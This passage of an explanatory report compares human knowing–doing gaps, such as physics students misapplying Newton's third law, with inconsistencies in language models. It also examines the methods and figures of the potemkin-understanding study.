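# Human knowing–doing gaps as a baseline for judging incoherence in language models

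## What a knowing–doing gap is and why language models need a human baseline

A knowing–doing gap exists when a person or a machine states a principle, definition or rule correctly and then fails a task that requires using it. Students show such gaps often enough that physics teachers have built tests to expose them. More recently, AI researchers have reported the same kind of gap in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some argue that the models fail in a way no human would. Testing that claim requires evidence about how people fail.

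Under Newton's third law, two objects that push on each other exert forces that are equal in size and opposite in direction. In Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques*, Mazur, a Harvard physicist, describes students who could recite this law and use it in numerical problems. Yet many of them said that a heavy truck hitting a light car exerts the larger force. When Mazur gave his own class a test with questions like this, one student asked whether she should answer the way he had taught her or the way she usually thought about these things.

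In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. They then asked it to fill in the missing last word in the third line of a short poem whose first line ended in "out", and it filled in "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

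That last answer adds incoherence to the gap, meaning a conflict between a system's own answers about one concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call the whole combination "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". Mazur's student, who wondered which of her two sets of answers to hand in, is a reason to be cautious about that claim. But she had a rival theory of forces to fall back on, and it is hard to think of a rival theory of rhyme under which "soft" would fit.

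### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers begin with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and a learning algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, whenever it predicts the next token incorrectly. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a checker can verify. The training text probably includes a textbook definition of a rhyme scheme many times, but it may never include a particular poem with a part missing.

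A prompt is the text a user gives the model. Unless the surrounding software copies earlier text into the new prompt, the model has no record of what it produced before. A student who defines a rhyme scheme on page one of an exam remembers doing so on page two, but a model that gets the two questions in separate prompts has no record of its first answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act through software tools, distinguishes this lack of memory between prompts from the knowing–doing gap, which it treats as a separate memory problem within a single task, where the model writes out a correct algorithm and then does not follow it.

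A model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities, which is called sampling. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. Even then, answers vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer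 may then change too.

One right definition followed by one wrong application is weak evidence of a knowing–doing gap, because a model that failed to produce a rhyme might produce one if sampled again. People also make occasional mistakes. To measure a gap, researchers need many items, repeated samples or both.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer line by line, while a reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Writing out the steps lets a model write the rule next to the case and fix a mismatch before answering.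 Many reports of knowing–doing gaps date from 2023 to 2025 and include models without this training, so a figure for "language models" means little without the model and date.

### Counting the gap

Suppose 100 students try to state a law and then answer one question that requires it. They fall into four groups, depending on whether they state the law correctly and whether they apply it correctly.

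| | Applies it correctly | Fails to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| States it correctly | 50 | 30 |
| Does not state it correctly | 5 | 15 |

Only the 30 students at the top right show a knowing–doing gap. The 15 below them also fail, but they never knew the law. The 5 at the bottom left succeed but cannot state the law, much as native speakers follow grammar rules they cannot recite.

The conditional failure rate is the share of application tasks failed, counted only where the matching statement task was passed:

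conditional failure rate = (states correctly, fails to apply) ÷ (all who state correctly)

For this class it is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. The ordinary failure rate on the question is 45 ÷ 100, or 45%, and it includes both students who have a gap and students who do not know the law.

Conditional failure rates can also mislead when one group states the law correctly more often than the other. Suppose a model attempts 100 such pairs of tasks, states the law correctly 98 times and fails 45 applications, 43 of them after a correct statement. Its conditional failure rate is 43 ÷ 98, about 44%. This is higher than the students' 37.5%, even though both failed 45 applications, because the students' figure leaves out a fifth of the class, mostly its weakest members, while the model's figure leaves out only two of its attempts. The imbalance is realistic, since the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested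 defined their concepts correctly more than nine times in ten. A fair comparison therefore has to show all four cells, not only the conditional failure rate.

*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a test of two small models on a bandit task, in which the player chooses among slot-machine arms with hidden payouts. At each step, the model had to work out a score for each of three arms and then choose an arm. PaperGuide-7B, a model tuned for reading research papers, identified the best arm in 16.5% of steps, and both identified and chose it in 8.3%. Its conditional failure rate, the share of correct identifications it did not act on, was therefore 49.7%. The comparison model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, identified the best arm in 13.7% of steps and both identified and chose it in 5.7%, for a conditional failure rate of 58.4%.

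Qwen's error rate of 58.4% is only a little better than chance, since a player who chose blindly among three arms would miss the best one about 67% of the time. Chance matters even more on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets half of them right. Mancoridis and colleagues account for this by doubling the error rate on such questions, so that a score of 1 means guessing. A score of 0.5 on their classification task therefore means that one answer in four was wrong.

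Models can also fail much more consistently than they would by guessing. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes a test with two separate prompts that were identical up to the final question. Both contained a history in which a source reported on which options paid off. One prompt asked whether the source was honest, and the other asked which of two new options pays. When Qwen models correctly answered that the source reports the opposite of every result, they still took its report at face value on the other prompt more than 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

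In the same experiment, the researchers put the answer into the prompt to check whether each model could read the task. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, scored only 62% on the question about the source and 78% on the question about the options. Both scores were below the 90% threshold set in advance, so the researchers did not interpret the rest of its results. More studies could use this check. Without it, the researchers could have mistaken a failure to read the question for a knowing–doing gap.

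Studies also differ in what they count as failing to act. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (August 2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, reports a "knowledge-to-action gap" where a model had the relevant clinical knowledge but did not commit to a decision. The gap ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. Gemini's figure was low because the model committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment. These percentages are far smaller than those for the small models in the bandit game, but the tasks and definitions of failure differ, so they cannot show that the gap has shrunk.

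### Why the human rate has to be measured

A baseline is a rate we use to judge another rate. If a model fails 44% of the tasks whose rule it has just stated, we can't tell whether this is peculiar to models until we know how often people fail comparable tasks after stating the same rule, which might be 5% or 60% of the time.

Writers on AI often supply this number from intuition. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the capabilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. "Simpler" presumably means simpler for people, so calling systems jagged already relies on a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that people might also fail their application tasks. They respond with examples of errors that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept would not make. They may well be right about rhymes,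 but their judgement is weaker evidence than scores from a human group.

Even experienced teachers can be unreliable at predicting their students' mistakes. In *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants*, Maries and Singh (2013) asked 30 physics instructors to predict the most common wrong answer to each question on a standard mechanics test, and compared the predictions with the answers of about 900 students. The instructors beat random guessing overall. But on a question about a chair at rest on the floor, 45% of them expected the most common wrong answer to be that no forces act on the chair, while only 1% of the students chose that answer after the course. Experience teaching the subject did not improve the predictions.

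In *Effect of written text on usage of newton's third law*, Boyle and Maloney (1991) gave some novices a written statement of the law and five sets of tasks about which of two objects exerts the stronger force. Only 29% of them answered as the law requires on all five sets, and the researchers found strong evidence that careless reading was not the reason. The standard was strict, since one wrong set was enough to fail, and having a law in writing is different from being able to state it from memory. Even so, the result gives reason not to assume that people will use a rule just because they have it in front of them.

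Comparable tasks are hard to arrange. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Wording alone can change the result. In *U-Shaped development of Newtonian concepts*, Camp (2010) studied middle-school students. Interviewers first asked them to explain a simple experiment, then asked how Newton's laws would explain it, then named a particular law, and finally asked about single forces. How much a student seems to know depends on how many of these prompts the student needs. The truck question does not mention Newton, so a student must first recognize that the third law applies. GPT-4o did not have to take a similar step because its poem prompt named the ABAB scheme.

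A human baseline also depends on which people are tested. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on who took it. It points to small convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is only a starting point for measuring a knowing–doing gap. Many of these adults could not state Newton's third law, for example, and the conditional failure rate would exclude them because it counts only people who can state the rule.

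Do language models have a different kind of knowing–doing gap from people, meaning one that no human group shows or one with a different kind of cause? Or do they have the same kind of gap, but with differences in its size, the tasks where it appears and the errors it produces?

This report first discusses what would count as a difference in kind, then reviews nine bodies of evidence. The first two are the study behind the rhyme example and research on mathematics students who state a definition but do not use it. The next three, from physics, cover students who answer against Newton's laws, models that take the same tests, and the habit of sorting problems by appearance instead of by principle. The sixth covers people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain the workings of everyday things. The seventh and eighth cover models that describe procedures they do not carry out and models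 that state rules they act against, each alongside human evidence. The ninth, which is the most direct and the scarcest, consists of studies that tested people and models on both knowing and doing.

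## Knowing that and knowing how, and what a difference in kind would mean

Philosophers argued about the gap between stating a rule and using it long before anyone measured it in a machine. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A boy who can recite the rules of chess but cannot make the required moves does not know how to play. Someone who has learned the game by watching which moves other players allow does know how to play, even if he cannot state a single rule.

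Ryle would have found nothing odd in Mazur's physics students. People can plan shrewdly and perform stupidly, he wrote, and he took this to be common knowledge. His target was a view he called the intellectualist legend, which holds that an action is intelligent because the person first thinks of a suitable rule and then carries it out. He argued against it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider a suitable rule.
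2. Considering a rule is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. To consider the rule intelligently, they must therefore first consider another rule, about how to consider rules.
4. The same applies to that rule, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle pointed to two steps in applying a rule that take good sense the rule doesn't supply. Someone about to rescue a drowning man knows thousands of maxims, including cooking recipes, and has to think of a relevant one. The rescuer then has to fit it to the situation, which no general rule describes in full detail. Mazur's students could have failed at either step, by not seeing that Newton's third law covers the truck and the car, or by seeing this and applying the law wrongly.

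Ryle also adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too and still does not see that the conclusion follows. More statements of this sort will not help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference. This may be part of why so few of Boyle and Maloney's novices used Newton's third law consistently, even with the law written out in front of them.

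### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Ryle's distinction was the standard view until 2001, when the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They replied that the regress depends on two assumptions, one of which is that people know how to do whatever they do. This is true only of what people do on purpose. A clown who tumbles deliberately uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If people can consider a rule without intending to, they need no know-how to do it, and the regress stops.

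The other assumption is that people must contemplate a fact before they can use their knowledge of it. Stanley and Williamson borrowed a counterexample from Carl Ginet. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using the knowledge that this will open it, without saying so, even silently. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, objects that the person might be contemplating the fact unconsciously. That is possible, but the regress requires unconscious contemplation in every such case, and there seems to be little reason to believe it happens that often. Ryle's argument still works against the idea that people must recite a rule before they act, which some scholars think is the only idea he meant to refute.

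On Stanley and Williamson's account, which Bzdak (2008) quotes in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle when she knows that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and thinks of it under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is the manner in which a person thinks of something. The account needs the practical condition to handle cases where someone knows such a fact but lacks the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells you, truly, that this is a way you could swim. You now know a fact about how you could swim, but you might still drown if someone threw you into the pool. Stanley and Williamson can answer that you don't yet know the fact in the practical manner.

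Critics find this notion obscure or circular. If thinking of a way of swimming practically just means being able to swim that way, the account still relies on ability. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already perform. But on her version, anyone who represents a task practically has the ability to do it, which is much of what Ryle wanted. Noë argues that grasping any fact takes some skill with the concepts in it, such as applying "red" to red things. If that skill were always knowledge of further facts, there would be a regress, and nobody could grasp a first fact.

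The two sides also disagree about whether knowing how requires ability. Stanley and Williamson describe a pianist who loses her arms and still knows how to play, though she no longer can. Noë answers that she is like a pianist with no piano, who has the ability but lacks the conditions for using it. Test designers face a similar problem, since someone can fail a task because of the test conditions rather than a lack of knowledge.

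In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) argues that his thesis seems surprising only because people think of knowledge of a fact as something to contemplate, when it can guide action directly. Much of his case, though, rests on the grammar of sentences such as "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concedes that his conclusions might not fit the findings of cognitive science.

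This dispute matters little for judging language models. Both sides agree that the would-be swimmer lacks something, which Ryle's followers call an ability and Stanley calls a practical way of knowing a fact. On either account, a student who recites Newton's third law but misapplies it has a knowing–doing gap. Neither account settles whether a model that does the same lacks what the student lacks.

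### Doing without being able to say

The dissociation between stating and doing also occurs in reverse, when someone can learn a new skill but not new facts. After surgeons removed tissue from both sides of his brain in 1953 to relieve his epilepsy, a man known as H.M. could no longer form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) describe him as acquiring new motor skills despite a profound and continuing amnesia.

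Other patients show the same pattern as H.M. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues gave 28 patients with damaged memory for facts a rotor pursuit task, in which a person tries to keep a pointer on a moving target. All 28 learned it normally. Amnesic patients can also learn to make some judgements normally. In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck asked amnesic patients and a control group to predict one of two outcomes from partly reliable cues. The patients improved from 50% correct to about 65%, at the same rate as the control group.

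These cases do not completely separate the two kinds of knowledge. H.M. retained his tracing skill from one trial to the next, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he could begin the task only after someone had told him again what it was. He therefore needed factual knowledge to use the skill.

Healthy people also do things whose rules they cannot state. Ryle gives the example of an English child, who may speak more grammatically than a foreign scholar who has mastered the theory of grammar. He offers this as an everyday observation rather than an experimental finding, but it is hard to dispute.

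Language models seem to show a similar gap. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether one word agrees with its subject, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains". In one test, they counted a model as correct if it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In the other, they asked the model which sentence was grammatically correct and told it to reply only with 1 or 2. They call the difference between the two scores the inarticulate gap. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

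| Model | Correct by probability | Correct when asked | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| TinyAya 3.35B (2026) | 75% | 55% | 20 |
| Qwen 3 30B (2025) | 78% | 69% | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B (2026) | 82% | 80% | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 76% | 82% | −6 |

Llama's large gap differs from that of Ryle's English child, who cannot state the rule but would presumably pick "many details remain" if asked which sentence was right. Chen and Jumelet asked the models only to pick a sentence, not to state a rule, and they give no human scores for comparison. They cite Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy's objection that models fail such questions because answering them takes a separate skill, following instructions. The results fit that objection fairly well. Models that had not gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions,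 showed a gap too. Among the Gemma 3 models, the gap in the seven languages with the most text online shrank from 23 points in the smallest model to 4 in the largest.

Before post-training, Gemma 4 scored 86% when measured by probability and 84% when asked. Post-training lowered the first score by about ten points and the second by only two, which made the gap negative without improving the model's answers. The negative gap is therefore not a sign that the model's explanations go beyond its knowledge. The study covers only agreement, and the models' reasoning was switched off.

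*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports gaps in both directions and describes them in Ryle's terms. When language models chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they tuned the settings used to train a machine-learning model, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices succeeded. Chacón Sartori links the reversal to how much of the relevant process the model could observe, but does not claim to have shown that this caused it. The estimate of the 61-point swing is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91 points.

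### What "different in kind" could mean

Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would answer as GPT-4o did about the rhyme. This could be a claim about which people show such a gap, what causes it, or whether the errors make sense together, and each claim needs different evidence.

The first claim is that no human group shows the gap. One well-documented group would refute it, so researchers would have to look well beyond university students, to children, beginners and people with brain damage, including patients who state a rule and then break it. Intuition is an unreliable guide here. H.M. got steadily better at a task while forgetting the practice, which many people would probably have called impossible before his case. Restricting the claim to healthy adults would make it easier to defend but less interesting.

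Comparing people with models also requires comparable tests. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a case where the tests were not comparable. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested versions of two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The models were nearly perfect at making "holds" agree with "man" when the two words were adjacent, but fell below chance when "near the cabinet" came between them. People generally do better on the longer sentences than the models did, so the failure looked peculiar to machines.

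But the people in such experiments received instructions, and the models did not. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen gave two versions of another model, Chinchilla, two example sentences before testing them. The smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost all the structures. Chinchilla is bigger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement. Still, both versions improved further with eight examples, which suggests that the lack of instructions had mattered.

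The claim that knowing–doing gaps have different causes in people and models is trivially true if it means only that brains and computer chips work differently. To be useful, it has to specify a cause that both could share, such as failing to notice that a rule applies or an old habit overriding the rule. Researchers can then change that factor and see whether the failure rate changes in both people and models.

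*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* comes close to this kind of test on the model side.

An allomorph is a form of a word that depends on the words around it, like "a" and "an". In this 2026 study, researchers found an internal feature that drives a model's choice between the two. When they varied that feature for made-up nouns, the model's choice of article shifted as expected, but its answers about whether the noun began with a vowel sound changed much less, and inconsistently. The researchers hold that human speakers use a single representation of a word's sound for both tasks. If so, the model's mismatch has a cause that people's mistakes about sounds do not share. However, the researchers did not test people, so their claim about human speakers is an assumption.

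Lappin argues more broadly that models process language differently from people even where their scores match. After reading a passage, people rate the next sentence closer to the middle of the scale, whether it is good or bad. A picture has little or no such effect on people, but it does affect the ratings of the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model that takes images as well as text, in this way. Lappin suggests that models retain material that people filter out. This is good evidence of different processing, though it concerns sentence ratings rather than failures to use a rule.

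Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models' ratings were often similar to people's, but he reports that their justifications reflected patterns in language, while people referred to facts and experience. He concludes that models reach the same answers as people for different reasons. The justifications are weak evidence for this, because the reason given for a rating may not be what caused it. In Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment, models often acted successfully while giving the wrong explanation.

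Lampinen's result and Hu and Levy's objection count against a difference in kind only to a limited extent. They show that a model can fail a test and still have the ability the test is meant to measure, but not that the ability works as it does in people.

The remaining claim is that a model's errors fit no single interpretation of the concept. Someone who thought ABAB meant that the first two lines rhyme would make predictable mistakes and defend them when asked. GPT-4o's answers about "soft" and "out" fit no such misreading. To test the claim, researchers would need many answers from the same model about the same concept, including repeated samples. They could then check whether any single mistaken rule reproduces the pattern of answers.

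They would have to do the same with people, whose errors may not fit a single rule either. Mazur's student had two sets of answers about forces and did not know which to give. Incoherent errors point to a difference in kind only if people's errors are orderly by comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues assume they are. Their argument depends on people misunderstanding a concept in so few ways that a short test can rule them all out.

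## Defining a concept and then using it: the potemkin study

A school exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions a teacher could ask about a subject, but people still treat a good score as evidence that the student understands it. AI developers give their models many of the same exams. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that whether a model's score is also evidence of understanding depends on how models misunderstand concepts. If they do so in ways that people never do, questions written to reveal human misunderstandings may not reveal theirs.

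### The formal argument

In the potemkin study, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haikus from other poems, while the fact that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 is not a concept. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f from X to {0, 1} that assigns 1 to every text someone treats as valid and 0 to every text they treat as invalid. Exactly one interpretation, c, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have, and M the set that models can have.

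A keystone is a minimal set of texts S such that any interpretation in H that agrees with c on everything in S must be c. Suppose, for example, that people understand haikus in only three ways. Some know that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three lines will do. The table shows which poems each group would accept as haikus, and adds a model that rejects everything.

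| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| "The pattern is 5-8-5" | no | yes | no |
| "Any three lines will do" | yes | yes | yes |
| Model that rejects every poem | no | no | no |

Here the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only people who understand haikus reject it. The model rejects it too, so it passes the test, but it also rejects real haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding when its interpretation agrees with c on every text in a keystone but differs from c on some other text. Each text on which they differ is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

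They conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if M = H. Elsewhere they write as if keystones were valid *only* if the two sets match, which is stronger than their argument supports. If models had some human misunderstandings and no others, M would be smaller than H and every keystone would still be valid. A keystone fails only if some model has a wrong interpretation that gives the right answer to every question in it.

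The bigger difficulty is that nobody can identify a keystone without knowing what is in H. Suppose one more person believes a haiku must be in Japanese. She rejects all three English poems, as the model does, and the 5-8-5 poem is no longer a keystone. The argument therefore holds only if human misunderstandings are few and structured, and research on physics students can test whether they are.

In their own benchmark, Mancoridis and colleagues use the definition of a concept as the keystone because "we have faith" that people who can clearly define a haiku understand haikus. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen describes a similar everyday assumption, that a person who expresses a thought understands it. Keyon Vafa, a co-author of the potemkin study, says in the same article that his field has no consensus on what it means for something to understand.

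Mancoridis and colleagues write that potemkins reveal modes of understanding that "humans, by construction, cannot exhibit". This is true only because of how they define the terms. If a student defines a haiku correctly and then misclassifies one, it follows that the definition was not a keystone for people, not that the student has a potemkin. So the framework can't show that people who define concepts go on to use them correctly.

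### What the models had to do

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme (a near rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models came out between May 2024 and January 2025, and only one, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model. Each model first defined every concept. The researchers graded these 224 definitions themselves and accepted 211 (94.2%). The models then did three kinds of task that involved applying the concepts.

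In the classification task, a model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. For literary techniques, the researchers wrote examples or took them from recent poetry competitions, and for game theory, they recruited economics PhD students to write them. For biases, they used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a particular bias, and the researchers used the majority view as the correct answer.

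In the generation task, a model had to produce an example that met extra conditions. One prompt asked for an example that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In the editing task, a model had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. The model might fill a gap in a haiku, or write a line of dialogue that would make a bias obvious.

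The potemkin rate is the conditional failure rate on these tasks, with one adjustment. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Since 94.2% of the definitions were correct, these figures are close to ordinary failure rates. The study does not report how models performed on the 13 concepts they defined wrongly, so it leaves out two of the four cells needed for a fair comparison with people.

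The adjustment doubles the error rate on the classification task, so that guessing scores 1. The other two tasks don't need it, because random text would almost never pass as, say, a haiku about friendship. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, and guesses are wrong half the time, the doubled rate is the share of questions it guessed on. But models can also be confidently wrong, and then the doubled rate can't be read as a share of questions.

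The plain error rates are therefore about 28% for classification and 40% for the other two tasks. One online critic complained that doubling inflates the results and published a revised table that mistakenly halves all three columns, which puts generation and editing at 20%. The study reports doubling only the classification values, and GPT-4o's results on literary techniques confirm this. GPT-4o produced one response for each of the 12 techniques and has a rate of 0.25, which is three failures out of 12. If the researchers had doubled that rate, the actual number of failures would be 1.5, which is impossible.

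(The conference version prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate in its main results and 0.55 in an appendix. The seven models' rates average 0.55, so 0.44 looks like an error.)

The averages hide large differences between subjects. This table gives plain failure rates, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
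| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at classifying games and worst at generating them. Much of this gap probably comes from the extra conditions in the generation tasks. For Pareto optimality, where no player can do better without another doing worse, a model had to build a three-by-three game with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any payoff. A model, or an economist, could understand Pareto optimality and still fail this task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL, both from 2024, failed every game theory generation task counted, but each had at most nine such tasks.

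At least one of the conditions appears to be impossible to meet. Some prompts asked for a symmetric game in which no number appeared twice across both players' payoffs. But in a symmetric game, payoffs depend on the strategies and not on who plays them, so two players who choose the same action must receive the same payoff. No game can meet the condition as printed. It appeared at random in half of the prompts, so it probably affected only three or four of the 63 responses, and it barely changes the overall rate. But people attempting the same tasks would have failed it too, and a pilot test on a few economists would probably have exposed the problem.

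Some of the models' errors on the Reddit posts may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key, because whether a worried boyfriend is showing "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement. The psychologists who judged the posts had each bias's definition in front of them, so the rate at which one of them disagreed with the other two would show how consistently trained people apply a definition. That would have been the study's closest thing to a human baseline, but the researchers report only the majority labels.

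### Do the models disagree with themselves?

A model that fails these tasks might have a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or it might have no stable idea of it. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five true and five false examples of each concept. In separate prompts, they then asked each model whether each of its own examples was an instance of the concept. If a model gives "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then answers that they are not one, its answers are incoherent.

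They double these scores too and report an average of 0.22, which means models contradicted themselves on about 11% of their own examples. The table gives plain percentages for all the tests so far, with the doubled scores halved.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Contradicts own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
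| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B (2024) | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| o1-mini (2024) | – | – | – | 8% |
| o3-mini (2025) | – | – | – | 2% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced about three-fifths of all the contradictions. On game theory, Claude contradicted 52% of its own examples, which is no better than chance. The other seven models averaged between 5% and 6%. The reasoning models did well, and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, the same company's model without reasoning training.

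Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins arise from incoherence and not merely from incorrect understanding. This is plausible for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not for the other models. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted its own examples, but it failed about half of its editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rates on generation and editing, but one of the highest rates of contradiction. If incoherence caused most of the failures, the models that contradicted themselves most should also have failed most, but they didn't.

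This matters for the claim that no human would answer this way. Under the framework, people's failures should come from consistent wrong ideas, so R1's failures could be more human than GPT-4o's. They could also come from awkward conditions or disputed labels. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that is wrong about a concept in the same way twice gets a perfect score for coherence.

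Incoherence doesn't fit the formal framework very well either. The framework defines an interpretation as a function, so it assigns one fixed value to each text. When a model presents a pair of words as a slant rhyme and then rejects the same pair, no single function describes both answers. The framework can describe stable misunderstandings, but the evidence that looks least human is of models giving inconsistent answers.

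### The automated test and its "lower bound"

The benchmark took a lot of manual grading, so Mancoridis and colleagues also built a test that models could grade themselves. It starts from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and runs as follows:

1. The model answers an MMLU question correctly.
2. It writes five new questions that test the same concept.
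3. It answers each new question.
4. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error added.
5. In separate prompts, it grades the original and altered answers as correct or incorrect.

A grade counts as a failure if the model rejects its original answer or accepts the altered one. On average, about 31% of grades failed, which gives a score of 0.62 after doubling. Before doubling, the rates ranged from 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

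The researchers call this a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. They argue that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both errors show a misunderstanding. When the model accepts a bad answer, the test misses a misunderstanding.

Their example involves Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that does not appear in the results. It correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered "third cousins". The model then graded this answer as wrong, but it was right because the two people share great-great-grandparents. The paper correctly counts this grading mistake as an error.

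But the argument covers only the original answers, and half of the grades are for altered ones. A model that answers every question correctly and approves everything it is asked to grade would grade all the original answers correctly and all the altered ones incorrectly. Its plain failure rate would be 50% and its score would be 1, the worst that guessing would produce. Mancoridis and colleagues sensibly added the altered answers to catch models that approve everything. But a habit of approving answers is little evidence of whether a model understands cousins, and a score that rises because of it is not a lower bound on misunderstanding. An altered answer might also still be correct, if the model failed to introduce a real error.

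The model is instructed to accept an answer only if it is completely correct, including its reasoning, so it could also reject a right original answer because of a small slip in the explanation or because the question it wrote was ambiguous. Doubling can't be part of a lower bound either. If 31% of grades reveal some kind of error, doubling gives 62%, but we know about errors in only 31% of cases.

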